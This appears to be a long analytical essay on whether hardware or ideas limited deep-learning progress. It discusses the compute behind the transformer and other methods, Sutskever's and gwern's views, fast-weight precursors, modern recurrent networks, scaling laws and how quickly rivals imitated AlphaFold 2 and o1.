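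"Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, used a single machine with eight P100 GPUs to train its models. Running at a quarter of its peak speed, that machine could have repeated every experiment in the paper in about three weeks. At the other extreme, the experiments on multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead, took more compute than training GPT-3.

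Nine of the 36 methods needed negligible FLOP. Eight of these are more efficient ways to do the same calculation. ZeRO, for example, divides the memory that training needs among many chips. Because the results are mathematically identical, researchers can check such a method with a few forward and backward passes instead of training a whole model. But ZeRO is only useful to someone with many chips, and its developers tested it on nearly 600 times as much hardware as the transformer team had.

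Barnett then asked how many of the methods researchers could still have developed under a limit on compute. They could have developed about half of them with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, and about half with no more hardware than eight H100 chips. If training GPT-2 took 10²¹ FLOP, 18 of the 36 methods fall within the first limit, but only 11 fall within both, because methods like ZeRO need little computation but a lot of hardware.

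The compute used for each paper's experiments also grew quickly, by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), excluding methods with negligible FLOP. Over seven years, that is a 660-fold increase. Computing speed per dollar rose by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so cheaper chips explain little of this growth. All eight methods dated 2024 used more compute than GPT-2.

This growth might mean that new methods have become harder to find on small machines, or that researchers use whatever machines they have. Barnett's finding that teams with more hardware used more FLOP fits the second explanation. Final training runs have grown even faster (Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate of 4.1 times a year for notable models), so published experiments have become smaller relative to the models that benefit from them.

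### The argument that hardware did not delay the discoveries

People who think ideas were the constraint can draw a simple argument from the catalogue. If researchers found most of the key methods on modest machines, they can't have been waiting for bigger ones. The methods from before GPT-3, which came out in May 2020, fit this argument particularly well. They make up 11 of the 36 entries, and eight of them took less compute than GPT-2. The experiments behind the transformer took about a twenty-fifth as much as GPT-2, and those behind AdamW took even less. The other three took more, but two of those are ways to split a large model across many chips, which are useful only to people who have many chips.

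The discoveries may have required even less compute than Barnett's numbers indicate. He points out that researchers with less compute would have run smaller experiments and abandoned unpromising ones sooner.

But a machine that was modest in 2017 would have been remarkable ten years earlier. The eight P100s had almost a quarter of the peak speed of BlueGene/L, the fastest computer in the world in 2005. Two gaming cards from 2012 would have needed up to 1.6 years for the same experiments. The catalogue is therefore good evidence that nobody in 2017 had to wait for a faster computer before inventing the transformer. It is also fair evidence that a well-funded group could have run the experiments several years earlier, but it is no evidence that an ordinary university group could have done so in 2005.

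### Sutskever on ideas and large experiments

People on both sides can quote Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. OpenAI (2024) published some of his emails with Elon Musk, its former co-chair, during a legal dispute with Musk. In February 2016, Sutskever told Musk that AI was out of reach because "we lack key ideas". He added that computers might also be too slow, but that nobody could tell. He thought big clusters of machines were worth having but mattered less than top people.

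Sixteen months later he put much more weight on compute. "95% of progress comes from the ability to run big experiments quickly," he wrote on 12 June 2017. He considered running many experiments at once much less useful. Until recently, he said, that was all a large cluster could do, so a university group could compete with Google. Now researchers could combine hundreds of GPUs to run one experiment a hundred times larger in about the same time.

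By coincidence, 12 June 2017 is also the date Barnett gives for the transformer paper, whose experiments ran on a single machine. Sutskever's email was the first of his regular updates to Musk on all of OpenAI's projects. His example of why compute mattered was OpenAI's program for playing the video game Dota 2. Every experiment for it already used more than 1,000 processor cores, and he asked for ten times as many GPUs within two months. His 95% figure was a rough judgement made to support that request, and he gave no calculation for it.

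A month later he argued that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train. If an experiment takes longer, he wrote, people struggle to keep all the details in their heads and improve on it, and if it takes less time, they use a bigger model. He concluded that hardware speed determines which breakthroughs are possible at any given time. He called this a statement about human psychology more than about AI.

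The best-known cases roughly fit this rule. AlexNet trained for about six days, GPT-2 for about a week and the larger of the 2017 transformers for 3.5 days. Training the smaller transformer on two gaming cards from 2012 would have taken 16 to 48 days, so by this rule their owner would have had to wait a few years for faster cards. The same email lists several key ideas that were still missing, but Sutskever expected people to find the right algorithms once they had hardware that could run the relevant experiments in 7 to 10 days.

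Sutskever was still OpenAI's chief scientist when Patel first interviewed him, after the release of ChatGPT. He no longer saw hardware as an obstacle to trying ideas, and said that "by and large hardware is just not an issue". He described new ideas as a modest part of his work, and said that understanding the results of experiments and deciding which to run next were more important.

Patel also asked how long deep learning would have been delayed if Sutskever, Hinton and a few other pioneers had never been born. Sutskever guessed perhaps a year, and at most a few years. He argued that GPUs would have kept improving until training a network was so easy that somebody would have stumbled on the same discovery. This argument rests on growing compute, although he had just said that compute was no longer the problem.

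Sutskever's remark that AlexNet used two GPUs and the transformer at most 64 comes from his November 2025 interview with Patel. He added that 64 GPUs of 2017 would be like two today. Even two is an overestimate, since 64 P100s had a lower combined peak speed than one H100 has in 16-bit arithmetic. By the time of the interview, he was running a new company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which had raised $3 billion. Patel put OpenAI's spending on experiments alone at $5 to $6 billion a year and asked how SSI would recognise the next transformer among 50 ideas without that much compute. Sutskever replied that larger companies spend much of their compute on serving customers and divide the rest among many projects, and that SSI had enough to prove its ideas.

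His emphasis on compute in 2017 helped him ask for GPUs, and his emphasis on ideas in 2025 helped him explain how a smaller company could compete. The two statements are still compatible, because testing an idea convincingly takes a certain amount of compute, and compute beyond that matters less. In his view, people in the 1990s had too little for such tests, and researchers today mostly have enough.

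### Experiments missing from the catalogue

Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers published, so his totals leave out failed attempts and early exploration. He suggests interviewing researchers to find out how much compute they used in total. Until someone does, the best available figures are for how developers divide their compute between a finished model and everything that came before it.

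The Allen Institute for AI, which develops the open Olmo models, has published unusually detailed records of its compute use. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) reports 813 development runs for an early series of models, which took 680,000 of about 1.65 million GPU-hours, or 41%. For the later Olmo 3 models, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that development took 82% of the compute. The paper attributes the increase to the number of training stages, each of which has its own settings and data to test. In pre-training alone the share was 68.5%, so the experiments took a little over twice as much compute as the final runs.

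Commercial developers show a similar pattern. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, March 2026) compared three companies' research budgets with the estimated cost of training the models they released.

| Developer | Period or model | Total R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
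| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| Allen Institute for AI | Olmo 3 | 8.34 million GPU-hours | 17.8% |

The company figures measure money, and experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, so the experiments' share of FLOP is probably lower than their share of spending. Research budgets also cover work that isn't a search for new methods, such as generating training text and training models that the company never releases. OpenAI's total is partly a guess, which Epoch AI based on press reports of documents for investors. These gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the research figure to $2 billion. With one year or three, the share for final runs would be about 12% or 8%.

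Research compute has grown since the transformer was developed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and used about half of its compute that year for research and training. Half of those chips would together have roughly ten million times the peak speed of the machine that trained the transformer.

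We can't use these ratios to work out how much compute it took to find any one method, but we can use them to test Barnett's result. If researchers used ten times as much compute as they reported, the search for the transformer would have taken 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about seven months on its eight GPUs at a quarter of peak speed. That is still less than half the compute for GPT-2. Multiplying every entry by ten lowers the number that fit under the GPT-2 cap from 18 to 14. Failed experiments would have to be a much larger share of the total to overturn Barnett's result.

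The catalogue also leaves out earlier work, which may matter more. In March 2017, three months before the transformer, *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (Britz, Goldie and colleagues, 2017) reported several hundred training runs at Google on English-to-German translation, the task for which the transformer first became known. The runs took more than 250,000 GPU-hours. If each GPU sustained 10¹² operations a second, which is plausible for the time, the study used about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, more than twenty times Barnett's figure for the transformer and close to the compute used to train GPT-2.

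Vaswani and colleagues, who developed the transformer, cite this study as evidence that their type of attention does worse than a rival type when the keys are long, and they introduced the division by √dₖ to solve that problem. This finding must have taken only a small part of the 250,000 hours, and the team might have discovered the problem without it. Still, the team's modest use of compute depended on large experiments that other people had already run.

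Finally, Barnett counts the compute needed to introduce a method, but convincing people that it works in large models can take far more. In his table, for example, the experiments that introduced rotary position encoding in 2021 took about 10²⁰ FLOP, and a 2023 study that adapted it to longer texts took a hundred times as much. For the transformer, the evidence that it works in large models came from the GPT models.

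### Why both sides can use the catalogue

The decisive experiments were small, which suggests that ideas were scarce, but they may have been small because researchers choose ideas their machines can test. If somebody in 2010 had an idea that needed a week on a thousand GPUs, they probably dropped it, and no paper recorded it. A list of successful methods will therefore contain mostly methods that needed little compute to test, even when a shortage of compute is holding the field back. Barnett's data can't rule this out, because he started with methods that succeeded.

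The catalogue also records how much compute people used, whereas the marginal test is about how much sooner they would have succeeded with ten times more. A small experiment might have come sooner if people had already learned from larger ones where to look. However, high spending on experiments doesn't prove that companies need all of them. Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the leaders can skip much of the exploration by learning what already works. MiniMax's higher share for final training runs fits this but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

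A count of methods also doesn't reflect how much each one contributed. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the progress up to 2023 to two of them, the transformer and the Chinchilla scaling laws. The Chinchilla experiments took about 2,600 times as much compute as the transformer's, or a third of what it took to train GPT-3. A cap at GPT-2's compute would have allowed the transformer, which contributed more, but ruled out the Chinchilla study, at least as DeepMind ran it.

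## Whether the ideas were within reach earlier

Barnett's catalogue contains only ideas that worked soon after someone proposed them. But researchers published several of the main ideas of deep learning decades before anyone built a successful system on them. Those delays could be due to a lack of compute, of other ideas, or of interested people, but not to a lack of the ideas themselves.

### Backpropagation and Shannon's text prediction

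Several people discovered backpropagation before it caught on. *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (Schmidhuber, 2022) gives the main dates. Henry Kelley published a precursor in control theory in 1960. Seppo Linnainmaa described the general method in 1970, though not for neural networks. Paul Werbos proposed training neural networks with it in 1982, extending ideas from his 1974 thesis. David Rumelhart independently rediscovered it at about the same time, and the experiments he published with colleagues in the mid-1980s made it famous.

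Schmidhuber notes that by 1985 computing was about 1,000 times cheaper than in 1970, and wealthier laboratories were just getting desktop computers. But compute was probably not the only obstacle. Werbos struggled for years to publish his work on backpropagation. Critics objected that the method might get stuck in a poor solution, and that real neurons send all-or-nothing signals, which have no slope to follow. dbrll trained a tiny transformer on a PDP-11 from the 1970s, so a laboratory of that decade could surely have run a small demonstration of backpropagation. Cheaper computers may have helped mainly by letting more people try it.

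Some of the later fixes are also older than they look. Kunihiko Fukushima introduced rectified linear units in 1969, and Schmidhuber considers dropout a version of a method that Stephen Hanson published in 1990. So researchers in 1990 already had the rectified linear unit, but they did not know that it would help error signals survive in deep networks.

The essay from MIT FutureTech starts its history of ideas with Claude Shannon. In 1948 Shannon showed how to predict English text from the words before it, and defined entropy, the basis of the loss that language models minimise today. He counted how often one word follows another, a method that quickly works poorly as the context gets longer. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens there are 2.5 billion possible pairs and about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ triples, most of which never appear in any collection of text. Shannon had the task and a way to score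 it but no good method, and Jeffrey Elman did not propose recurrent networks for predicting the next word until 1990.

### The fast-weight networks of 1991

Schmidhuber published the most striking precursor of the transformer, the fast-weight network, in 1991. An ordinary network's weights stay fixed once training ends. In a fast-weight network, one network learns to change the weights of another as input comes in, and these changing weights act as short-term memory.

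Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, show how close this is to attention. For each input xₜ, the first network of 1991 computes two lists of numbers, aₜ and bₜ. The memory W and the output y are then

Wₜ = σ(Wₜ₋₁ + aₜbₜᵀ),  yₜ = Wₜxₜ

where aₜbₜᵀ is the table of every number in aₜ multiplied by every number in bₜ, and σ is a non-linear function.

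Now take the transformer's attention and remove the softmax. The output for a token is the sum of the values v of all tokens so far, each multiplied by how well its key k matches the current query q:

yₜ = Σⱼ vⱼ(kⱼᵀqₜ) = (Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ)qₜ

The second form only moves the brackets. But the part now in brackets is a table that grows by one product per token, so the same calculation can run as

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ,  yₜ = Wₜqₜ

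This is the 1991 rule with values and keys in place of a and b, without σ, and with a separately computed query in place of the raw input. The equivalence is exact, but only for attention without softmax. The "linear transformers" developed around 2020 replace the softmax with a simpler function and keep its normalisation, which the 1991 design lacked.

Leaving out the softmax limits how much the model can store. A standard transformer stores the key and value of every token, whereas W has a fixed size. With keys 64 numbers long, no more than 64 can be at right angles to one another, and beyond that the stored items interfere. In Schlag and colleagues' tests, linear attention began to make errors at about 60 stored pairs, while softmax attention had trouble only above 500. They reduced the problem with a "delta rule", which corrects the value already stored under a key instead of just adding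 to it. *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) describes the delta rule as a remedy for the limited memory.

The linear version performed moderately worse than the standard transformer. On Wikipedia articles, a standard transformer with 90 million parameters reached a perplexity of 29.6, against 33.0 for the linear version and 31.5 when it used the delta rule. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. In English-to-German translation, the standard transformer scored 27.7 BLEU and the linear version 26.8.

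The linear models in these results kept the rest of the modern transformer design, including a deep stack of layers and several attention calculations side by side, so the results make the 1991 design look closer to a finished transformer than it was. Schmidhuber had none of those other parts in 1991, and he had no computer that could have used them. A workstation of the time, at five million operations a second, would have needed about 21,000 years to train the smaller transformer of 2017. Schmidhuber's claim that he published transformers with linearised self-attention in 1991, "apart from normalisation", is right about one equation but overstates how much of the full design he had. He acknowledges that a history featuring so much of his own group's work seems to imply a conflict of interest.

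He makes a similar claim about pre-training. In April 1991 he described a stack of recurrent networks, each of which learned to predict its next input and passed on only the inputs it failed to predict. By 1993 the system could solve tasks with more than 1,000 successive steps. The training task resembles GPT's, but its purpose was to shorten long sequences so that another network could learn from them.

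Fast weights did not lead directly to the transformer, whose inventors started from the attention that people had added to recurrent translation networks. According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), Ba and colleagues had already shown in 2016 that attention without normalisation is equivalent to the fast-weight networks of the 1990s. The idea was therefore in print for 26 years, and was even connected to current work, without anyone seeing what it could become.

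### Inventions with several inventors

Independent discovery is common in science. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases and argued that an invention becomes nearly inevitable once a society has the elements it combines. Robert Merton, who called such discoveries "multiples", noted that some occur almost simultaneously and others years apart.

The gap between separate discoveries of the same idea matters a lot in judging whether it could have come earlier. If people find the same thing within a few months, something they all needed has probably just become available. Schlag and colleagues credit self-attention, in which the tokens of a text attend to each other, to three papers from 2016 and 2017, so the transformer's central component would very likely have been developed even without Google's team. If the discoveries are many years apart, as with backpropagation,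 the idea was within reach by the first date and something else delayed its use.

When similar discoveries cluster in time, though, the timing alone doesn't show whether a new idea or faster hardware made them possible. The self-attention papers came after both the attention mechanism of 2014 and several years of faster GPUs, and either could have led to them.

Lists of multiples also leave out ideas that were within reach but that nobody found, so multiples can be frequent even when many ideas are missed. Suppose each reachable idea has one discoverer per decade on average, and that discoveries happen independently. By the Poisson formula, 26% of the ideas would have two or more discoverers in a given decade, but 37% would have none.

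Merton also called it "adumbrationism" to treat any faint resemblance in older work as a full anticipation. An example would be crediting Rosenblatt with backpropagation because he used the phrase "back-propagating errors" in 1962, when he had no general method for training deep networks. The connection between fast weights and linear attention is much stronger, because the algebra links them.

### Ideas as a product of hardware

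MIT FutureTech accepts that many ideas came early, but argues that the missing ones depended on hardware. In its account, cheaper computing leads to impressive results, which attract more researchers and investment, and these in turn produce new ideas. Cheaper computing also favors methods that perform better when given more computing power.

The years around 2012 fit this well. Schmidhuber's group used GPUs to set a record on handwritten digits in 2010, which a reviewer called a "wake-up call to the machine learning community". The group's next network won four image-recognition contests in a row between May 2011 and September 2012, and AlexNet's victory came weeks later. Soft attention and the Adam optimiser followed in 2014, residual networks in 2015, layer normalisation in 2016 and the transformer in 2017. AlexNet's success is probably part of the reason so many useful ideas arrived in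 the five years after it.

However, the essay's own examples from the 1940s to the 1960s show that people can have important ideas with hardly any compute. The argument is stronger for questions that only an experiment can settle, such as which kind of normalisation trains best. It is also stronger for the adoption of ideas than for their invention.

Another problem with using the chain to show that compute was the only real constraint is that one of its links is people. If better hardware helped by attracting thousands of new researchers, then the field had also been short of thinking, and researchers who thought ten times faster might have supplied some of it without new chips. With fewer results to guide them, they would have wasted more effort. The essay doesn't estimate how long any link takes, so it is hard to say how many years extra compute would have saved.

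### Trial and error, or a series of logical steps

gwern's proposal for a tutorial, *You Could’ve Invented Transformers*, gives both sides something to use. gwern writes that researchers found the transformer through "a huge amount of trial-and-error", but that people now understand it well enough to derive it step by step.

The derivation starts with counting word sequences, as Shannon did. Counts give no information about rare phrases, so the next step gives each word a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar words, and trains a small network to predict the next word from the last few. To handle longer passages, the network slides the same pattern detectors along the text. But information from distant words then has to pass through many layers, so the next design lets every position influence every other through fixed weights. The step after that is attention, in which the network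 calculates how much weight each word should give the others. gwern calls this the trickiest step and thinks a tutorial might need to cover cruder versions first. The remaining steps add information about word order and run several small attention calculations side by side.

Each step looks within reach of a good researcher in 2010. But gwern calls the sequence an imaginary history, and some of its intermediate designs are newer than the transformer. MLP-Mixer, which mixes all positions with fixed weights, dates from 2021. Gwern has suggested that people found such designs by seeing how much of a transformer they could remove. The steps also look easier to anyone who already knows the result.

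The derivation would have taken less trial and error if each step brought a visible improvement. Suppose there are eight steps with three plausible choices at each. If a small experiment can identify the right choice every time, 24 experiments are enough. If only the complete design beats the alternatives, there are 3⁸ (6,561) combinations to try. The tutorial is written as if the first case holds, with predictions improving at every step. The real search was probably somewhere in between, since the transformer's lead at small scale could disappear without Adam or layer normalisation.

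gwern gives no figure for the "huge amount" of trial and error. The experiments in the transformer paper would have taken only about three weeks on its one machine, so the phrase fits the work of the whole field better than the published work of that team.

### Deleting the transformer from history

In 2021 gwern and Paul Christiano argued online about what would have happened without the transformer, as part of a discussion about whether AI progress comes in sudden jumps. Christiano did not think the gain from LSTMs to transformers was large enough to be a good example of such a jump.

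gwern thought it was a clean break. LSTM language models had hardly ever had more than 100 million parameters, and the curves that Kaplan and colleagues published suggested that larger ones would gain little. Without the transformer, gwern argued, OpenAI would have spent $10 million on a recurrent GPT-3 and found that it went nowhere. The field would then have settled for small models until somebody found a new approach or had far more compute. For evidence, gwern pointed out that no recurrent network had turned up that scaled as well as the transformer.

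Christiano replied that the outcome depended on what other research people would have done, which nobody could observe "by simply looking". Attention was already a popular addition to LSTMs when the transformer appeared. He asked whether, in gwern's imagined world, attention had never caught on or people had used it widely without thinking of self-attention. Depending on the answer, he thought gwern might be right about the consequences, but he was less interested in a counterfactual he found implausible.

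Christiano had the better argument about method. After 2017, anyone who wanted a strong language model could use a transformer, so there was much less reason to improve recurrent networks. Their lack of progress up to 2021 is therefore weak evidence of how much they would have improved if they had been the best option available. Some people were already working on their main weakness, which was that they ran slowly on GPUs. In September 2017, three months after the transformer paper, Tao Lei and colleagues posted a simplified recurrent network designed to run much faster.

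### Recurrent networks since the dispute

Researchers have since returned to recurrent networks, and their results allow a better test of gwern's claim. *M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan et al., 2026) gives two reasons why the older ones fell behind. First, an LSTM's memory is a single list of numbers, which is small for the size of the model. Many newer designs use a table instead, much like the fast weights of 1991. Second, an LSTM trains slowly because it has to process tokens in order. If each update is linear in the memory, a computer can combine the steps in groups and get through 4,096 tokens in about 12 rounds, using an algorithm from the 1980s.

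Networks with these changes compete well with transformers. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* compares 380 training runs of a modernised LSTM with 292 of a transformer, at up to 7 billion parameters and 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. The LSTM had the lower loss at every compute budget. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the transformer, because the researchers, who include the LSTM's co-inventor Sepp Hochreiter, trained both designs with a recipe developed for their own. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for another recurrent family in *Mamba-3*. At 1.5 billion parameters, their best version beat a transformer by an average of 2.2 percentage points on a set of language tests.

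These designs contain ideas that nobody had in 2017, so the older recurrent networks are a more direct test. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) trained 7-billion-parameter versions of the LSTM and the GRU, a simpler relative from 2014. Instead of going through the tokens in order, they treated all the steps as one system of equations, guessed a solution and improved the guess for every token at once. Three rounds of improvement were enough. This was up to 665 times faster than the naive step-by-step method, but they had to simplify the networks so that each number in the memory updates independently of the others. Mishra and colleagues think this makes the networks considerably less capable, so they trained ordinary GRUs in sequence instead.

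| Network | Danieli and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | Mishra and colleagues, 410 million | Mishra and colleagues, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9.55 | 23.32 | 14.94 |
| LSTM | 9.16 (simplified) | not tested | not tested |
| GRU | 9.19 (simplified) | 25.80 | 14.80 |
| Mamba-2 | 8.62 | 22.93 | 13.73 |

The numbers are perplexities, comparable only within a column. The GRU in the last column, which is the most relevant to the dispute, uses 1.1 billion of its parameters on each token and was trained on 100 billion tokens. That comes to about 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or two-thirds of the estimate for GPT-2. At this scale, a recurrent layer from 2014 predicted text as well as attention did, so gwern's claim that recurrent networks could not usefully grow past 100 million parameters looks wrong.

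Recurrent networks are still bad at finding a particular fact in a long passage. On tasks that require this, Mishra and colleagues' older recurrent networks scored about 20 points below Mamba-2, which itself does worse than a transformer. GPT-3 attracted attention partly because it could learn a task from examples in its input, and a recurrent version might have been much worse at that. Developers now often combine recurrent and attention layers, with one attention layer for every seven recurrent ones. One recurrent layer in use, Gated DeltaNet, derives from the delta rule that Schlag and colleagues developed from the fast-weight networks.

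These experiments also put the old recurrent layers inside a modern network, with feed-forward layers between them and careful normalisation. Gundlach and colleagues tested a single-layer LSTM with much less of this surrounding structure, which may partly explain why it scaled so badly. Residual connections and layer normalisation existed before the transformer, so researchers could have added them to LSTMs even if the transformer had never been invented. It is less clear that they would have come up with the full design, or trusted it enough to train a model with billions of parameters.

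Without any form of attention, researchers could still have built something like GPT-2, but they might have taken much longer to build a model that learned from examples in its prompt as well as GPT-3 did.

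## Why large language models were not attempted sooner

GPT-2 and GPT-3 mostly repeated an existing method at a larger size. The question is therefore why nobody decided sooner to pay for a large training run.

### One remembered fact

Dynomight thinks nobody trained GPT-2 in 2005 because nobody knew that 10²¹ FLOP was enough to train a useful text model. Dynomight imagines that civilisation collapses and people take a thousand years to get back to the technology of 2005. All they remember about language models is that 10²¹ FLOP is enough to train a statistical model on a huge amount of text so that it can write useful text. Dynomight calls it debatable whether they would build one with the computers of 2005 or wait for those of 2018, but thinks they would do it at an earlier stage of technology than people really did. Similarly, the Romans had no reason to explore the Atlantic, but they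 might well have learned to build the ships if they had found a chest of gold labelled as coming from an island in the middle of it.

In the thought experiment, the remembered fact gives the descendants a reason to spend the money and also a hint about how to spend it. In 2005 the obvious way to model text was to count word sequences, which takes only a few operations per word. Even spread over two trillion words, 10²¹ FLOP comes to 500 million operations per word. The descendants could work out that counting was the wrong method and that they needed a model that did a great deal of calculation on each word. They would also know not to give up if a model trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP was disappointing. They still wouldn't know about attention or the Adam optimiser, and might spend years on designs that failed.

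### From a gamble to a forecast

A training run that costs K is worth paying for if p × V > K, where p is the chance of success and V is the value of success. At the price of computing on Titan, training GPT-2 would have cost about $120,000 in 2012. A company that valued a working text generator at $10 million should have tried if it put the chance of success above 1.2%. But if it expected to need a hundred full-size attempts, the cost would have been $12 million, and it would have lost money even if success were certain. In 2012 nobody had a good way to estimate the chance of success, the value or the number of attempts.

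Dynomight contrasts early work on language models with the moon landing. In 1961 the American government understood the physics of getting to the moon and badly wanted to go. Researchers working on language models in 2000 did not know how to make them much better, what that would cost, how long it would take or how good the resulting models would be.

The scaling laws of January 2020 replaced some of this guesswork with arithmetic. For models of a suitable size, Kaplan and colleagues fitted the formula

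L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.05

where L is the loss and C is the compute in petaflop/s-days. GPT-2 used about 11.6 petaflop/s-days, for which the formula gives a loss of 2.35. GPT-3 used 3,640, which gives 1.76. From the curve that OpenAI published with GPT-3, gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, calculates 1.73. The two figures are for somewhat different collections of text, but they are very close, considering that GPT-3 had over 100 times as many parameters as the largest model behind the formula. (Gwern also writes that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, but that compares a number in bits with one in natural logarithms. In the same units, the loss fell by about a quarter.)

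Nobody could tell from the formula what a model with a loss of 1.76 would be able to do. Gwern gives the example of choosing "he" or "she" to match a name earlier in the sentence. This choice comes up so rarely that always getting it right, instead of guessing, lowers a model's average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. An ability that any reader would notice can therefore barely change the loss. OpenAI could forecast GPT-3's loss before training it, but had to train the model to find out how well it could learn a task from a few examples. Gwern knows of nobody who predicted this ability quantitatively.

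Even so, a predictable loss made it much easier to justify the spending. In his November 2025 interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever said companies love scaling because it is "a very low-risk way of investing your resources", whereas paying researchers to find something new might produce nothing. A sceptical commentary in Fortune (2025) also traces much of the enthusiasm for scaling to the 2020 paper. "Very low-risk" fairly describes how predictable the loss is, but it understates the financial risk. Fortune (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spends more cautiously than his largest competitors because a slight miscalculation could ruin the company.

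OpenAI had already trained GPT-2 before the curves were published, so the curves cannot have first persuaded it to scale up. Amodei, who worked there at the time, told Patel in 2026 that he still holds the view he set out in "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He dates that document to 2017 but also remembers that the first GPT had just come out, which would make it 2018. Either way, a few people were willing to bet on scale before they had the formula. The formula helped them make larger bets and gave other people a reason to do the same.

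### Why so few people believed in scaling

One argument for scaling needed no experiments. To predict text perfectly, a model would have to understand everything the text depends on, including facts, logic and people's motives. Gwern calls this "logically impeccable" but never found it convincing before GPT-3, because it did not indicate what resources would be needed. Training might take more text than exists, or an impossibly large model. Computer scientists already had several methods that solve AI in theory but would need a computer bigger than the universe. The model might also go on memorising superficial facts without learning to reason, or its design might be incapable of abstraction.

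Gwern thinks the method would have worked but needed more compute and data than anyone would risk until a few believers got a few million dollars. Gwern also thinks that even recurrent networks would probably have worked. This is hard to reconcile with gwern's 2021 argument that a recurrent GPT-3 would have failed, though later experiments with recurrent networks mostly support the earlier view.

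Google had perhaps the best opportunity to try. In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) trained a model there on up to two trillion tokens by counting sequences of up to five words. Jeff Dean, now Google's chief scientist, says in Patel's *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer* that the translation system using the model took 12 hours per sentence. He helped cut this to about a tenth of a second by storing the counts in the memory of 200 machines. Patel asked them both whether they had seen the model as a step towards AI. "Not really," said Shazeer, who later co-invented the transformer. They were right about counting, which could never have become GPT-2. Predicting the next word looked important to Shazeer only after he saw results from a different kind of model. He said that early neural language models struck him as "doing something extremely cool", and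 that predicting the next word seemed the best problem in the world.

By 2017 Google had the transformer, the text and the computers. Gwern blames its failure to build GPT-3 on a lack of conviction. Google Brain, one of its two main AI groups, was too focused on practical uses. DeepMind, the other, expected to assemble intelligence from many separately designed parts, and would scale up a part only after it had shown promise. AlphaGo Zero had shown that DeepMind had enough hardware. Gwern was judging from outside, but Google's co-founder Sergey Brin has since said much the same. Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* quotes him as saying that Google "underinvested" after the transformer paper and did not take it seriously enough. He added that the company was afraid to release chatbots because they "say dumb things".

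People also drew opposite conclusions from the same result. In Amodei and Midha's *Improving AI* (2023), Amodei recalls that GPT-2 could translate a sentence into French when given five examples, though the translation was terrible. Some people saw a bot that translated badly, while Amodei and his colleagues saw an ability nobody had trained the model to have and expected it to improve with size.

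According to gwern, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1998 that supercomputers powerful enough for AI would exist long before the breakthrough, but that their owners would reserve them for work such as physics simulations, so AI would have to wait for cheaper machines. BlueGene/L, which belonged to a nuclear weapons laboratory, fits this prediction very well. Because Moravec made it in advance, it is better evidence than most explanations of why nobody tried.

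Gwern recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that many researchers first called the GPT-3 paper disappointing. By May 2022 several organisations had trained similar models, and people were dismissing the result as obvious. Gwern still expected the largest companies to keep such models from the public for fear of bad publicity, and later called this the essay's most important wrong prediction. ChatGPT's success made these companies more afraid of falling behind.

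### Imitation after a demonstration

If a lack of belief holds people back, a successful demonstration should bring imitators quickly. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, whom gwern quotes, thought the one real secret of the atomic bomb was that it was possible. He wrote that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already "some 50% of his way" there. Dynomight applies this to AI and concludes that companies gain little safety by hiding a model's details after they have shown what it can do.

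Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two recent examples. The first is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, and before DeepMind published the full method, a small academic team had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold. On one accuracy measure from a protein-prediction contest, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, about half as much as AlphaFold 2. That estimate is doubtful, because Epoch AI seems to have assumed that the team did not use the fast matrix circuits on its 64 V100 chips. If the team did use them, at the same utilisation, the total would be nearly 6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

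The second example is o1, which OpenAI announced in 2024 as the first reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Several other developers had reasoning models within months. One of these, DeepSeek-R1, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with a very rough guess of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. Epoch AI has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks.

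These cases are good evidence that people find a method faster when they know it works, but the imitators also had other advantages. The RoseTTAFold team knew that AlphaFold 2 used attention and predicted three-dimensional structure directly from protein sequences. The companies that copied o1 already had large language models, experienced staff and thousands of chips. If someone had demonstrated GPT-2 in 2005, very few people in the field could have trained a large neural network, so imitation would surely have taken longer.

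GPT-3 itself had a slower effect. Gwern noted that 152 days after OpenAI published the paper, nobody had announced a comparable model, or even one larger than Microsoft's earlier model with 17 billion parameters, and took this as a sign that other laboratories still did not believe in scaling. The delay is rather weak evidence of that, because training alone might take three months, and most laboratories would first have had to write software and buy chips.

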